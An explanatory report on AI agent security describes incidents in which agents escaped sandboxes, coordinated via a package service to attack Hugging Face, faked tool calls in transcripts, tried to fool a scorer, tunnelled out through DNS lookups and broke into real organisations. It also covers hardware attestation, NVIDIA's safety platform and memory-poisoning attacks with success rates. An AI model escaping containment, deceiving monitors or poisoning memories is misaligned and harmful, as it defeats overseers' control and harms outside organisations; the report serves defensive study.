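METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. On 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

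About 1,200 agents eventually used this main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

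The agents had little to gain from the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the test by calculating the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They spent much of their later work trying to fool that scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions to the tasks. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

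METR thinks that by working together, the agents did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts and reported the results to the group. In several cases an agent broke its own run but gave the others useful information about the system. Engineers often judge a sandbox by what the program inside could do, but here they would have had to consider what 1,200 programs could do if each could use the others' discoveries.

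METR's counts are more reliable than its explanations. It had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, which it estimates covered more than 90% of the agents' activity on that board. But its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. METR says it can't rule out that this model, which had taken part in the incident, gave a misleading picture of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They did not assess the company's safeguards or its response, so the account of which controls failed comes from OpenAI.

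### Detection and response

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The on-call staff who investigated the alert of 27 June found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, so they had the essential facts two weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the messages even after the outage in July.

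OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Most of the agents on the board stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, though METR could not establish why, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned a burst of unusual activity in its own research systems. Its staff discovered the link to the attack when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

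The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container. They opened the store with credentials they stole from a compromised machine. A secret store is outside the sandbox only if nothing the agents can take over has permission to read it.

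OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It required a small virtual machine for every run in that research environment. It also denied all outgoing traffic at first, and later removed the package service from the environment. It has since described a design with two independent layers of network control and a rule that on-call teams should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but people also received an alert in June and let the test continue.

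Some of the records are in doubt. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that METR read. A company can avoid this doubt by using software outside the sandbox to record commands at the point where they take effect.

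### Open by mistake: Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, the machines were connected, so the models did not have to escape from anything to get online. When a search for the flag led to a real company, the models mostly treated it as part of the exercise. They used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords.

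In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in its written reasoning, the model noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. In the third, an internal test model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into an application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

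Anthropic calls these operational failures more than alignment failures, because the models were largely following instructions under a false description of their environment. That distinction is fair for most of the runs but weaker for Opus 4.7. It mattered little to the organisations affected, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. The false description may even have done harm, since a model correctly told that it had internet access would have had more reason to check whether a company was real.

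Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but Anthropic had been running tests for months before anyone looked, and the earliest incident dated from April. Trying to open an outside web page from each machine before the test would probably have exposed the connection.

### OpenAI's second failure, on 20 September

OpenAI had strengthened its controls by September, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements were insufficient. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what happened.

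An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Its search tool returned unrelated results. It tried other search engines and a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked them. It then found that DNS lookups could still reach the public internet and used them to send questions to an outside chatbot. After testing the route, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked for ways to search or browse the web.

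Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that this time monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has added blocks at two independent layers. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

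OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI also says its training already penalised this behaviour correctly, so the penalty was not enough to prevent it.

### Weak technology, wrong settings and permitted channels

The incidents had different causes, and a stronger sandbox would have helped with only some of them.

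Weak isolation technology played a part in the July incident. Two agents gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July, and others used a published kernel flaw to get out of a container on 19 July. A separate small virtual machine for each agent would have made both steps harder. But agents had already reached the internet on 8 July. When one of the agents that had taken over a virtual machine tried to connect directly, the network controls blocked it. It got out through the package service instead, a route also open to agents that had not taken over anything. If OpenAI had given every agent its own Firecracker virtual machine but left that service in place, the agents could probably still have reached Hugging Face.

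Configuration was the whole problem in Anthropic's case and much of it in September, when the rules for web traffic worked but the rules for name lookups did not. The shared credential in July was also a configuration choice. Better sandbox software does not fix such settings. Companies find them by testing from inside the sandbox, and must retest after each change because an unrelated update can reopen a route out. OpenAI now plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environments to find these weaknesses.

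The package service was a permitted channel, a route that the owner had opened on purpose. It also had previously unknown flaws, which JFrog could repair once OpenAI reported them. But the agents' first message board did not depend on a flaw, because any service that many agents can read from and write to can carry messages between them, even when every component works as designed.

Later reports describe the same problem on the open internet. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents writing thousands of messages on a public wiki, apparently to coordinate, without breaking into it. OpenAI has described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents registered accounts with outside network providers. GPT-5.6 Sol made a server inside its test environment reachable from the public internet. The Institute considered this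 unsanctioned because it involved real services outside the test and the task didn't require it. An access rule that lists only addresses can't distinguish reading a wiki from writing on it, or using a provider's website from opening an account there.

### Whether useful agents can do without the network

The obvious objection to strict isolation is that it makes agents useless. An accounts agent without network access can't receive an invoice or prepare a payment, and a programming agent without packages can't build most modern software. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness based on what it understood of the threat at the time. Providing packages was reasonable, and any company that runs programming agents faces the same choice.

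Cutting off access can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In May the agents left notes because they needed files they couldn't reach, and in September the agent looked for a way out after its search tool failed. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Hard tasks also gave agents more time to look around, so the comparison doesn't prove that impossibility was the cause. It is still a good reason to give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't finish a task, and to check that their tools can do the job.

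Most agents need far less than general internet access, and a company can often allow an agent a single operation instead of a full connection to a service. The accounts agent only needs to submit payment requests, so a proxy can accept that one kind of request, check its fields and refuse everything else. For email, the proxy could let the agent reply only to addresses already on file. An injected instruction to send the supplier list to a stranger would then fail, although an attacker who controlled a real supplier's mailbox could still receive the list.

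The company can handle packages similarly by preparing an approved set in advance, giving each agent a read-only copy, and having a person or a separate program fetch anything new. Agents would then have no shared place to write and no service that fetches pages for them. In July, this would have removed their main message board and their main route to the internet. The drawback is that an agent may wait an hour for a package it could have downloaded in seconds. OpenAI's new rules for its research systems are similar. High-risk work gets at most a stored copy of the internet, and other work gets live pages only after a case-by-case decision.

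Companies can also loosen controls as they learn which ones interfere with legitimate work. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI deliberately started with conservative controls for a limited internal release, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since that release resumed. A few weeks of limited use is weak evidence, but starting with strict controls and relaxing them seems safer than starting with loose ones and tightening them.

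Narrow access is useful even for a company like Maria's, whose agent handles invoices and isn't trying to win a hacking test. Such an agent may be less likely to attack its surroundings. In early experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to do so during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself and on one benchmark. Attackers may also try to make the agent misbehave, and narrow access limits the damage whatever the cause. Restricting access takes Maria's company relatively little work because the agent has so few legitimate destinations.

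Even if the company narrows the accounts agent's access and starts a new virtual machine for every invoice, the agent still needs its stored memory. Its sessions can therefore use that memory to leave text for one another, much as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. The company can restrict who writes to the memory, but if it stops sessions from sharing it at all, the agent will have to ask for every supplier's account number again.

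## Hardware attestation of an agent's runtime

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can do to a machine, but it doesn't stop the machine's owner from interfering with the agent. Suppose Maria's company runs the accounts agent in a Firecracker virtual machine on a rented server. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, gives each one its memory and can normally read all of it. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, such as a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider or an intruder, could copy the agent's private key, read its supplier files, or change an account number just before the harness signs a payment request.

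Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data to work with it. Confidential computing uses features of the processor to protect data while a program is using it. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, survey how far confidential computing can protect AI agents. They consider some of the hardware mature enough for targeted uses but find no established system that protects a whole agent.

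### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area in which the hardware isolates a program's code and data from the rest of the machine's software, including the operating system and the hypervisor. On current servers, the processor encrypts the area's memory. The hypervisor still controls when the program runs, but it can't read the program's data.

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, such as the code that handles a payment key. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a company can move an existing harness into one with few changes. But any flawed library in the virtual machine is then inside the same protected environment as the secrets. Arm's older system, TrustZone, is common in phones, and its newer one, CCA, can protect virtual machines.

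None of these covers the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), where large models usually run. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own protected memory, and the main processor encrypts data before sending it there. Protecting the rest of the agent still requires a system such as TDX or SEV-SNP on the main processor.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A TEE would protect an attacker's program just as well as the company's. Before Maria's company sends the agent any secrets, it therefore needs evidence of which program is inside. Remote attestation provides this evidence. Suppose the company keeps the agent's payment credential in a vault on its own premises:

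1. **Measurement.** When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents, including the harness. The company already knows the correct hash because it built the software.
2. **Challenge.** The vault sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
3. **Signed report.** The virtual machine creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then requests a report from the processor, which signs it with an attestation key that the chip maker has certified.
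4. **Verification.** The vault checks the signature, the random number and the processor's software version, and compares the measurement with its list of approved software.
5. **Release.** The vault encrypts the payment credential with the virtual machine's public key, so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it.

In simplified form, the report contains

(m, v, n, SHA-256(pk))

where m is the measurement, v the version of the processor's security software, n the random number and pk the public key. If an intruder changes one line of the harness, m no longer matches. Yesterday's report contains the wrong n. An intruder who copies today's report still can't decrypt the credential without the private key.

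Hardware attestation is stronger than SPIRE's usual check of a program, which relies on the operating system to report accurately. The two can work together. *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Birkholz, 2025) describes how a program can use attestation to obtain a credential with a stable identifier. The accounts agent could then keep its name when the company updates the harness, even though the measurement would change.

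### Which parts of an agent the hardware covers

Most of the research that Forough and colleagues review is about protecting a model while it answers a single request. An agent also keeps memory, calls tools and works with other agents, and the evidence for protecting these activities is weaker.

| Part of the agent | Protection available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and documents in use | Strong inside a TEE | Malicious text remains malicious |
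| Model weights | Strong if the GPU is also protected | A model altered before measurement still passes |
| Cached model state | Available in protected GPU memory | Timing and memory-access patterns may leak information |
| Conversation history | Protected while in the TEE's memory | Saved copies need separate protection |
| Vector stores | None in deployed systems | The operator may read or alter them |
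| Tool calls | Research systems can check and authenticate them | The outside service may misuse what it receives |
| Messages between agents | Research systems can authenticate them | No standard way to combine evidence from a long chain |

Cached model state is the set of intermediate results a model saves for each token to avoid recomputing them for every new one, and it can reveal the conversation. Forough and colleagues explain that the LeftoverLocals vulnerability let one customer of a shared GPU reconstruct another's conversation from data left in the GPU's memory. Protected GPU memory addresses this kind of direct access. Researchers have also put the cache in TrustZone, but TrustZone's small protected memory limits the cache's size.

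Conversation history is harder to protect once the harness saves it. The company could encrypt the saved file with a key that the vault releases only to an attested runtime. The cloud operator then couldn't read the file but could still replace it with an older encrypted copy. Suppose the company discovers a fraudster's account number in a supplier's file and changes it to the right one. If someone restores last week's copy, it will decrypt normally and the fraudster's number will be back. To detect this, the agent needs a version counter that the operator can't turn back.

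A vector store is a database that represents text as lists of numbers, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Agents often use one for long-term memory, and it may hold months of confidential work. Forough and colleagues say no deployed confidential-computing framework protects these stores. They propose running the database in a TEE and requiring attestation for each retrieval. Such a system would have to keep users' records separate and show that results were current, without exposing the whole index.

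For tools, the survey points to Omega, a research system that checks each tool call against a policy inside the TEE before allowing it. Another research system, AttestMCP, adds proof of a tool server's permitted capabilities to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The survey cites tests of 847 attack scenarios in which MCP's design raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23–41% compared with similar connections without MCP. AttestMCP can show which server sent a message, but not whether the message is safe to follow.

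The hardware also does not protect data once the agent sends it elsewhere. If the accounts agent uses a rented model, its harness sends the supplier's account number to the model provider with the prompt. The number stays protected only if the provider has its own TEE and lets Maria's company verify it.

### What the protection costs

In benchmarks on Intel TDX and the H100, GPU protection reduced throughput by 4–8%, with smaller losses when the GPU handled many requests together. Arm CCA added 22% overhead when a model ran on a local device. The survey puts the overhead of encryption methods that compute on data without decrypting it at 100 to 10,000 times, so a one-minute task would take between 100 minutes and almost a week.

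Given these figures, overhead is a weak reason to reject TEEs, at least for a single agent that handles invoices. But the figures measure text generation, not the performance of complete agents. Researchers have done less work on models with more than 405 billion parameters and on many agents sharing a GPU.

A 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research company IDC, which Forough and colleagues cite, found that 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing. Of the organisations surveyed, 18% had it in production and the other 57% were testing it.

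Forough and colleagues recommend putting the TEE boundary around the most valuable secrets. Maria's company could put only the payment proxy, with the payment key and the £5,000 limit, in a TEE. An intruder who controlled the server then couldn't copy the key or remove the limit. This would probably be more useful than protecting a whole agent that sends its prompts to another company anyway.

### When an agent changes after start-up

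Suppose the accounts agent passes attestation at 9:00 and opens a connection to the payment service. At 11:00 an employee adds a browser tool to the agent. The connection stays open, and the service still relies on evidence from before the change.

Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, address this problem in a draft posted at the IETF. They want the evidence to cover the machine, the agent's models, tools and policies, and some of its current context. They set two requirements:

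- Before a high-impact operation, the other party must be able to obtain fresh evidence about the agent's current state. The evidence must apply only to the existing connection, so that nobody can reuse it on another.
- The check should be quick and should not necessarily require a new connection.

Under these rules, the payment service could request new evidence at 11:05, before accepting a payment. It would detect the browser tool and refuse the payment until someone approved the change.

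The processor's original measurement doesn't include a tool added later, so other software has to record it. Some platforms, including TDX, have measurement registers that running software can update but not overwrite. Before loading a tool, the harness could update a register r as follows:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(tool))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The harness can't remove the tool from the record without restarting the virtual machine. But the payment service has to trust the harness to record every tool before loading it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the harness might load a tool without recording it.

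Jiang and Wang describe what a protocol should do but don't specify one, and their draft expired on 17 May 2026. Related work continues at the IETF, where *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to deliver evidence: in reply to a challenge, as a one-way message, or as a continuing stream. If an agent makes only a few payments a day, a challenge before each one seems sufficient. A stream would suit a system that has to react as soon as an agent's tools change.

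The two parties also need a common format for describing the agent. The IETF's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, another draft, defines claims about the integrity of a model's weights, the origin of its training data and the rules for its access to data. A company that rents its model would depend on the provider for the first two claims.

Qin and colleagues object that repeated attestation keeps the evidence current but doesn't give the agent a lasting identity with a history. A stable name, such as the one Birkholz describes, partly solves this problem, because the payment service could record each measurement and approval under the accounts agent's name.

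Long chains of agents remain a problem even with frequent checks. When the payment agent contacts the payment service, the service can verify the payment agent's runtime, but that evidence does not cover the accounts agent that passed on the task. Forough and colleagues find no complete method for combining evidence across such a chain.

### NVIDIA's platform: software controls and optional hardware

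NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The launch post, *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), compares agents with web pages, which became safer when browsers isolated each page instead of trusting its code. The platform combines OpenShell, an open-source runtime, with Sentry, a monitoring system that requires NVIDIA hardware.

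According to NVIDIA, OpenShell enforces its rules in software through four components:

- **Sandboxes** restrict the files and networks that each agent can reach. The restrictions also apply to code the agent writes and to programs it starts.
- **A supervisor** for each sandbox checks outgoing requests. It can allow an agent to read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps real credentials outside the agent's environment and adds them only to approved requests.
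- **A gateway** manages the sandboxes and their policies across an organisation.
- **A policy prover** uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits set by the operator. If it doesn't, the prover identifies an action that would exceed them.

For the accounts agent, the supervisor could allow requests to read the approved supplier list but block changes to it. The prover could check whether the policy permitted such a change by another route. It would cover only the permissions the company had included in the prover's model, so it couldn't find an unknown flaw in the payment service.

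OpenShell's controls depend on the host machine's software. Sentry adds a separate layer on BlueField-4, a network device with its own processors. NVIDIA says BlueField runs security services in its own trusted domain, isolated from the host. If an agent escaped its sandbox and took over the host's operating system, it could try to switch off the supervisor but would not automatically control BlueField.

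Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD system, BlueField sits on the agent's path to its model. Sentry can therefore watch the agent and cut it off from the model. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate a threat within milliseconds, even on a compromised host. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that NVIDIA has given few details on how this works, and that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Maria's company could use OpenShell on an ordinary server, but without Sentry.

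Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that NVIDIA told Reuters the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible if OpenAI had also chosen the right rules. But OpenAI had deliberately allowed access to the package service, and the same permission in OpenShell would have left open much of the route the agents used. Sentry might have detected the agents' unusual activity, though OpenAI's staff had already let the test continue after one alert.

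OpenShell and Sentry mainly protect other systems from the agent, while a TEE mainly protects the agent's secrets from whoever runs the machine. These aims can conflict, because a monitor that inspects an agent's reasoning has to be able to read it. If the cloud provider operates the monitor, Maria's company gives up some of the privacy that a TEE would provide.

OpenShell's isolation also doesn't prove which model is running. Trend Micro, a security company that reviewed OpenShell before the September release, found no cryptographic proof that the model in the sandbox was the one the organisation had approved. Remote attestation could help provide that proof when the organisation runs the model itself.

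### Attacks on the hardware and trust in its makers

Attestation is reliable only if the processor's signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to observe data passing between a processor and its DDR5 memory. The processor encrypts that data, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secrets, including attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a convincing report for software running outside a TEE, and the vault will release the payment credential to that software.

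The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its software. A cloud provider's staff may have both, and they are among the people a TEE is supposed to protect against. Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a risk that confidential computing doesn't solve. A company can reduce the risk by also checking that the machine belongs to a provider with well-guarded buildings, but it then has to trust the provider again.

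Side-channel attacks infer secrets from effects such as timing or memory access, without reading the protected data. Forough and colleagues cite Foreshadow, an older attack that recovered keys from SGX. Language models may create further opportunities for these attacks because they generate tokens in a regular sequence, but researchers haven't studied this systematically in TEEs. Even without breaking the encryption, a cloud operator may see when an agent calls a tool and how much data it sends. At Maria's company, that could reveal the weekly payment run but not the account numbers.

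Poor design can also expose secrets without any flaw in the chip. Some systems save time by keeping only part of a model's computation in a TEE and disguising the data they send outside. A February 2026 attack exploited a popular version of this method that reused secret values. The attack recovered the weights of an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model in about six minutes, and it also worked at the scale of a 405-billion-parameter model. Keeping the whole computation in protected memory avoids this weakness.

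The company also has to trust the chip makers to protect their signing keys, fix flaws and withdraw trust from compromised processors. Using a protected H100 with an Intel or AMD processor means trusting two makers. If their attestation services fail, a vault that requires fresh evidence can't release credentials and the agent stops working. The vault could accept older evidence during an outage, but a delay seems safer for payments.

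### Approved code can still make a bad payment

Even hardware that works perfectly doesn't stop the white-text fraud. A fresh attestation just before the fraudulent payment would still show the approved software and tools in a genuine TEE.

Forough and colleagues stress that a TEE will faithfully run an agent with a harmful goal. It will also run a model that someone altered during training, if the company approved that version. The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's agents in July, which began in environments that OpenAI had set up. A check of their software at start-up would probably have passed them all.

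Attestation can make it easier to investigate a fraudulent payment made by an agent. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes linking signed records of an agent's actions to evidence from the hardware. Each record would include the action, the authority for it and the outcome. An investigator could then be more confident that a particular runtime had made the payment, but would still need to find out why.

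An agent's memory might contain a false account number, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect from the cloud operator just as it would a genuine one.

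## Experiments that plant false memories in agents

An attacker can put a false account number in an agent's memory without breaking into a machine, because the agent may save the number itself during its normal work. Security researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning. Since 2024 they have reported success rates from zero to almost 100%. The rate depended largely on what access they gave the attacker, how the memory worked and what it already contained.

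### How one bad input becomes a lasting fault

Suppose an invoice gives a fraudster's account number as the paper supplier's new one. The fraud lasts only if the model selects the number to keep, the harness stores it, a later session retrieves it, and the model in that session treats it as correct.

It is often easy to get an agent to accept a false memory. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four ways agents come to write to long-term memory. An input may tell the agent to remember something, or the agent's standing instructions may tell it to save whatever seems useful. The harness may save the summary it makes when it compacts a long conversation, and some agents turn a finished task into a written procedure for next time. Only the first requires a command from the attacker. With the others, the attacker's text can succeed by looking useful,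 appearing several times, or being part of a task that the agent completes.

An agent trusts a planted memory partly because the memory has lost its original context. In the email, the account number appears beside a stranger's address and a request for money, but the supplier's file lists it only as the supplier's account number. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent with memory might save the instruction as a preference and forward every later invoice too.

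### What the attacker can reach

Some experiments let the attacker write directly to the memory store. A dishonest administrator or the company that hosts the database could do this, and so could anyone who can edit a public source where the agent looks things up. In others, the attacker only supplies text through ordinary channels, either as a user or as an outsider whose emails, web pages or documents the agent reads.

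The risk also depends on who shares the memory. If an agent keeps one memory for a whole department, a malicious colleague can ask it questions that leave misleading records, which the agent may retrieve when it works for Maria. If Maria's memory is private, the colleague would first have to get into her account. An outsider would not need access to her account, because text from a supplier's email can enter her private memory when the agent reads it.

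### AgentPoison, ChatGPT and MINJA

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker the most access. The attacker could add entries to the memory store and insert a short trigger phrase into the user's request. The store was a vector store, which represented entries and requests as lists of numbers and returned the entries whose numbers were closest to the request's. A search program looked for a phrase that gave the requests containing it numbers close to each other and far from those of ordinary requests. The poisoned entries contained the same phrase, so the store returned them when the phrase appeared in a request and rarely otherwise.

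The researchers attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent, running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 models. They added 20 poisoned entries to the driving agent's 23,000, four to the question-answering agent's 10,000 and two to the hospital agent's 700. In 81.2% of tests, every entry the agent retrieved was poisoned. The attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of tests. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average. Chen and colleagues report an average attack success rate above 80% in their abstract, but that figure matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of final effects. The accounts agent's attacker would struggle to meet these conditions, because a stranger who sends invoices can't write to the store or choose Maria's words.

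In the same year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could plant false memories without such access. He got ChatGPT to save false memories about its user by having it process a document or web page that he controlled, and the memories carried over into later conversations. The demonstration proved that the attack could work on a widely used product, but it did not measure the success rate.

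Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested how an ordinary user could plant false information in a shared memory. In one version of their MINJA attack, the attacker asks a hospital agent normal questions about patient A, adding a claim that A's data are now stored under patient B. The agent looks up B and saves the exchange as an example for future use. The attacker then repeats this with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, until the stored questions look normal. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples and copies their reasoning.

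Dong and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o that handled hospital records, online shopping and general questions. They used 10 or 15 attack questions for each target. On average, 98.2% of these left the intended record in memory, and 76.8% of later questions about the target led the agent to repeat the planted reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. It is not directly comparable with the rate Chen and colleagues reported, because they measured the final effect, which is harder to achieve than getting the agent to repeat the planted reasoning.

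### Attacks from outside

The accounts agent's most likely attacker is an outsider who can only send it text, and the most useful studies of that case are from 2026. Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each of their 3,240 test cases hid one attack in material such as an email, a file or a web page. The team first checked whether the agent had saved the attacker's message, then started a new session with a related request to see whether the message affected the answer.

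OpenClaw saved the message in 34% of cases on average, and HERMES in 67%. Saved messages affected the later session 17% of the time with OpenClaw and 65% with HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Since both programs used the same model, the gap must come from the harness. HERMES saves information more readily and puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests a search. The tests are limited to one model, and in the email, Slack and web cases the researchers placed the attack directly in the prompt, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

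Yang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the memory system. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna worked through a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, each in a new session. The attacker added text to a single tool result in the first session and then did nothing more. In the banking tasks, for example, the attacker tried to make the agent send $10 to a certain account.

The share of later tasks in which the attack worked is the product of two rates:

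P(attack works) = P(poison retrieved) × P(agent acts on it | poison retrieved)

A-MEM, which saves each session as a note and links related notes, retrieved poisoned text in 90% of later tasks. The agent acted on the text in 23% of those, so the attack worked in 21% of later tasks. Graphiti, which returns short statements about how people and things are related, retrieved poisoned text in only 33% of later tasks. The agent was just as likely to act on the text once it was retrieved, so the attack worked in 8% of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word but left it out of the statements it returned.

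The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrite the attack for each memory system, using feedback from practice tasks. This made the attack more effective on all five systems. With Letta, which loads a block of core memory into every session, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of those tasks in which the agent acted on the poison rose from 24% to 64%.

The rewritten attacks also worked more often in later tasks than in the session where the text first appeared. With Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 10% of those first sessions and in 21% of later tasks. All five systems showed the same pattern, so a security test that ended with the first session would have made these agents look safer than they were.

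| Study | Agents and models | Attacker's access | Poisoned material | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Driving, questions, hospital records; GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | Writes to the store and adds a phrase to the user's request | 2, 4 or 20 entries | Final effect occurs | 62.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | Hospital records, shopping, questions; GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Ordinary user of a shared memory | 10 or 15 questions per target | Agent repeats the planted reasoning | 76.8% |
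| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and HERMES; GPT-OSS-120B | Outsider whose text the agent reads | One attack text per test | Agent saves the message and it affects a later session | About 5% and 43% |
| Yang and colleagues | One agent with five memory systems; GPT-5.6-Luna | Outsider who controls one tool result | One attack text per run | Attack works in at least one later session | 15–46% before rewriting; 30–71% after |

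### What happens when the memory is already full

Many of these tests began with an empty or nearly empty memory, which helps the attacker because the poisoned entries have little competition. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a hospital agent to measure the effect. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient. With a small Llama model, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

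Success also depended on how many memories the agent retrieved, which was three per question in those tests. When Sunil and colleagues raised this to ten and let the attacker ask four questions instead of two, the success rate rose again, to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. Retrieving more memories gave the poisoned ones more chances to reach the prompt.

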